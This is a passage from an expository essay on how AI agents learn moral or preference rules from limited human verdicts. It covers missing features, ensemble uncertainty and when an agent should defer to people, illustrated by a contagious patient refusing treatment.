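For rule sets, the equivalent check is the smallest number of verdicts that any candidate gets wrong. With the contagious patient's verdict added to the original four, the best monotone rule set gets one of five wrong. This is weak evidence of a missing feature, because if each verdict has a 14 per cent chance of being mistaken, five verdicts will include at least one mistake 53 per cent of the time.

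Suppose the ethicists then judge 20 more patients who all have the same recorded description. Ten are contagious, and the ethicists answer "try again" for those and "accept" for the other ten. Counting the original four verdicts, the best rule set gets 10 of 24 wrong, and even the unrestricted class can't do better. Occasional slips by the ethicists are unlikely to explain that many errors. Bobu and colleagues warn that it takes much more evidence to show that a richer class fails, because some hypothesis in it can usually explain each input on its own.

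### Different decisions about the same description

*Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of pattern in treatment records. In its example, treatment A is better for patients with low blood pressure and treatment B is better for the rest. Doctors always choose correctly, but the records omit blood pressure. If a quarter of patients have low blood pressure, an analyst using a standard method may conclude that B is better and that doctors choose wrongly a quarter of the time.

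Using only the recorded facts, their program first finds the goals that best explain the decisions. It then holds these goals fixed and looks for the smallest patient-specific adjustments that make the decisions look nearly optimal. An unlimited adjustment could explain any decision, so only the smallest one is informative. They report that, in tests on simulated navigation, a cancer simulator and intensive-care records, the adjustments grew in proportion to the missing information and changed little when an unimportant feature was missing.

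The result estimates how much information may be missing but doesn't identify that information. It also depends on trusting the doctors. Someone who trusts the records more than the doctors could conclude from the same data that a quarter of the decisions were wrong. If none of the recorded patients was contagious, there is no variation for the program to explain.

Another recent method starts from a list of features and looks for ones the teacher neglected. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, observe that a feature people care about usually varies little between their demonstrations. Their robot compares the variation in each feature with simulations of people who do and don't attend to it. High variation may mean that the teacher doesn't care about the feature or was concentrating on something else, so the robot names the feature and asks for more demonstrations.

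In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, these explanations raised a normalised performance score by 0.021 on average. The score fell by 0.018 when the robot asked for demonstrations without guidance, and by 0.016 when it first showed what it had learned. The explanation always named the right feature, so the study didn't test whether the robot can diagnose the problem in real people.

The successor paper, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), has the robot ask a person which of two movements they prefer. The robot keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, starts over on the neglected ones, and assumes that features a language model rates as irrelevant have weights near zero. In simulations, this beat a standard method by 13.0 per cent after five questions and 11.3 per cent after ten. A study with 12 people also found significant gains, but the robot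 again received the correct diagnosis.

Merker and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the diagnosis carry over to the robot. If the language model had rated harm to others as irrelevant, the robot would start out nearly certain that it didn't matter. If harm to others weren't on the list, neither method could be used to ask about it.

### When a group of models agrees for the wrong reason

Developers often train several neural networks and use the disagreement among them to measure uncertainty due to lack of knowledge. *Position* (2025) tests this on artificial data with almost no random noise. The networks were systematically wrong in the same way, so they disagreed little, and their estimates of the noise included these errors. *JUCAL* (2026) describes the same effect when linear models are fitted to a strongly non-linear pattern, and argues that the problem disappears with flexible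 enough models. More flexible models may help when the candidate rules are too simple, but they can't supply a fact missing from the data.

A good fit to past data is not much reassurance either. *ParetoEnsembles.jl* (2026) reports a test in which six constants in a model of blood clotting were wrong by 30 per cent. The program adjusted the other ten parameters to compensate, so the model's predictions still followed the training data closely. But the 95 per cent prediction intervals contained the true curve at only 31 to 48 per cent of time points.

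Networks can also agree because of how they were trained, even if the data leave the answer open. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) gives an example in which the probability of "yes" in some cases is equally likely to be ε or 1 − ε. Under an assumption about training, disagreement between the networks shrinks to zero as training continues, no matter how many networks there are. If ε is 5 per cent, the correct uncertainty is still 0.71 bits. The right hypothesis may well be available in this example, but the trained networks no longer represent the alternatives.

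### Widening the class

The obvious way to handle the contagious patient is to add a feature that records whether treatment would protect other people. Suppose this feature is yes-or-no, can only favour trying again, and was "no" in all four judged cases. There are now 36 possible cases. The number of consistent monotone rule sets rises from 3 to 244, and the number of open cases from 2 to 15. Coverage falls from 89 to 58 per cent.

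The woman's case is now open, as it should be. If the ethicists answer "try again", that answer no longer contradicts the verdict on the man with the antibiotic, and it settles three similar cases as well. But the hospital doesn't know in advance which feature it has missed. If it added ten such features as a precaution, and none appeared in the judged cases, coverage would fall to 28 per cent, and the agent would make fewer mistakes but be much less useful.

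A separate test for unfamiliar patients could leave the rules as they are, but it has to use information that the rules can't mention. A test that compared only harm, benefit and autonomy would not flag the woman as unusual. A test that compared her full notes with those of earlier patients might flag her because of the newborn, but it might also flag a patient for having an unusual job. No test of the notes will help if nobody wrote down who she lives with.

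### What each approach loses

| Way of handling open cases | A feature is missing | The rules are too simple | The verdicts contradict each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow one rule set | Wrong verdict until someone objects | Wrong verdict until someone objects | Nothing to follow unless the learner drops a verdict |
| Weigh the rule sets | The right verdict can have zero probability | Confidence in the least bad candidates | All probabilities are zero if verdicts count as infallible |
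| Answer only if all agree | The guarantee fails without warning | The guarantee fails, and coverage may rise | No rule sets left to agree |
| Ask if they disagree | No question about a falsely settled case | No question about a falsely settled case | A person has to find the cause |
| Leave open cases undecided | The old precedent applies until someone records the new fact | Wrong outcome if a factor can favour either side | Some cases may still have a forced outcome |

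An agent that weighs rule sets by harm would still fail to protect the newborn, because all three candidates have the carer accept the refusal. The agent gives "try again" no chance of being right, so it calculates the expected harm of wrongly accepting as zero, however terrible the outcome would be. The agent could reserve some probability for none of its candidates being right. If this gives "try again" a 1 per cent chance of being right, the carer should ask again when wrongly accepting is more than 99 times as bad as wrongly pressing the patient.

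That may be true of the woman, but the agent can't see what makes her different, so it would have to assign the same harm to every patient with her description. If it sets the harm high enough to protect the newborn, the carer presses everyone who fits that description. If it sets the harm at the level for an ordinary patient, the reserve probably changes nothing.

An agent that asks a person for judgments can also ask about some settled cases, chosen at random. If it asks about one in 20, and one patient in 100 resembles the contagious woman, it will ask about such a patient only once in every 2,000 patients on average. The ethicist also has to see more than the agent's description, because she would probably say "accept" if she were told only that there is some harm, some benefit and a fully autonomous refusal.

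Once someone notices the newborn, the precedent view works better than the others. The danger to the child is an opposing factor that the old precedent lacked, so recording it is enough to reopen the question. The carer doesn't have to overturn the verdict on the man with the antibiotic, but she needs somewhere to record the danger, and the agent has to accept a factor that wasn't on its original list.
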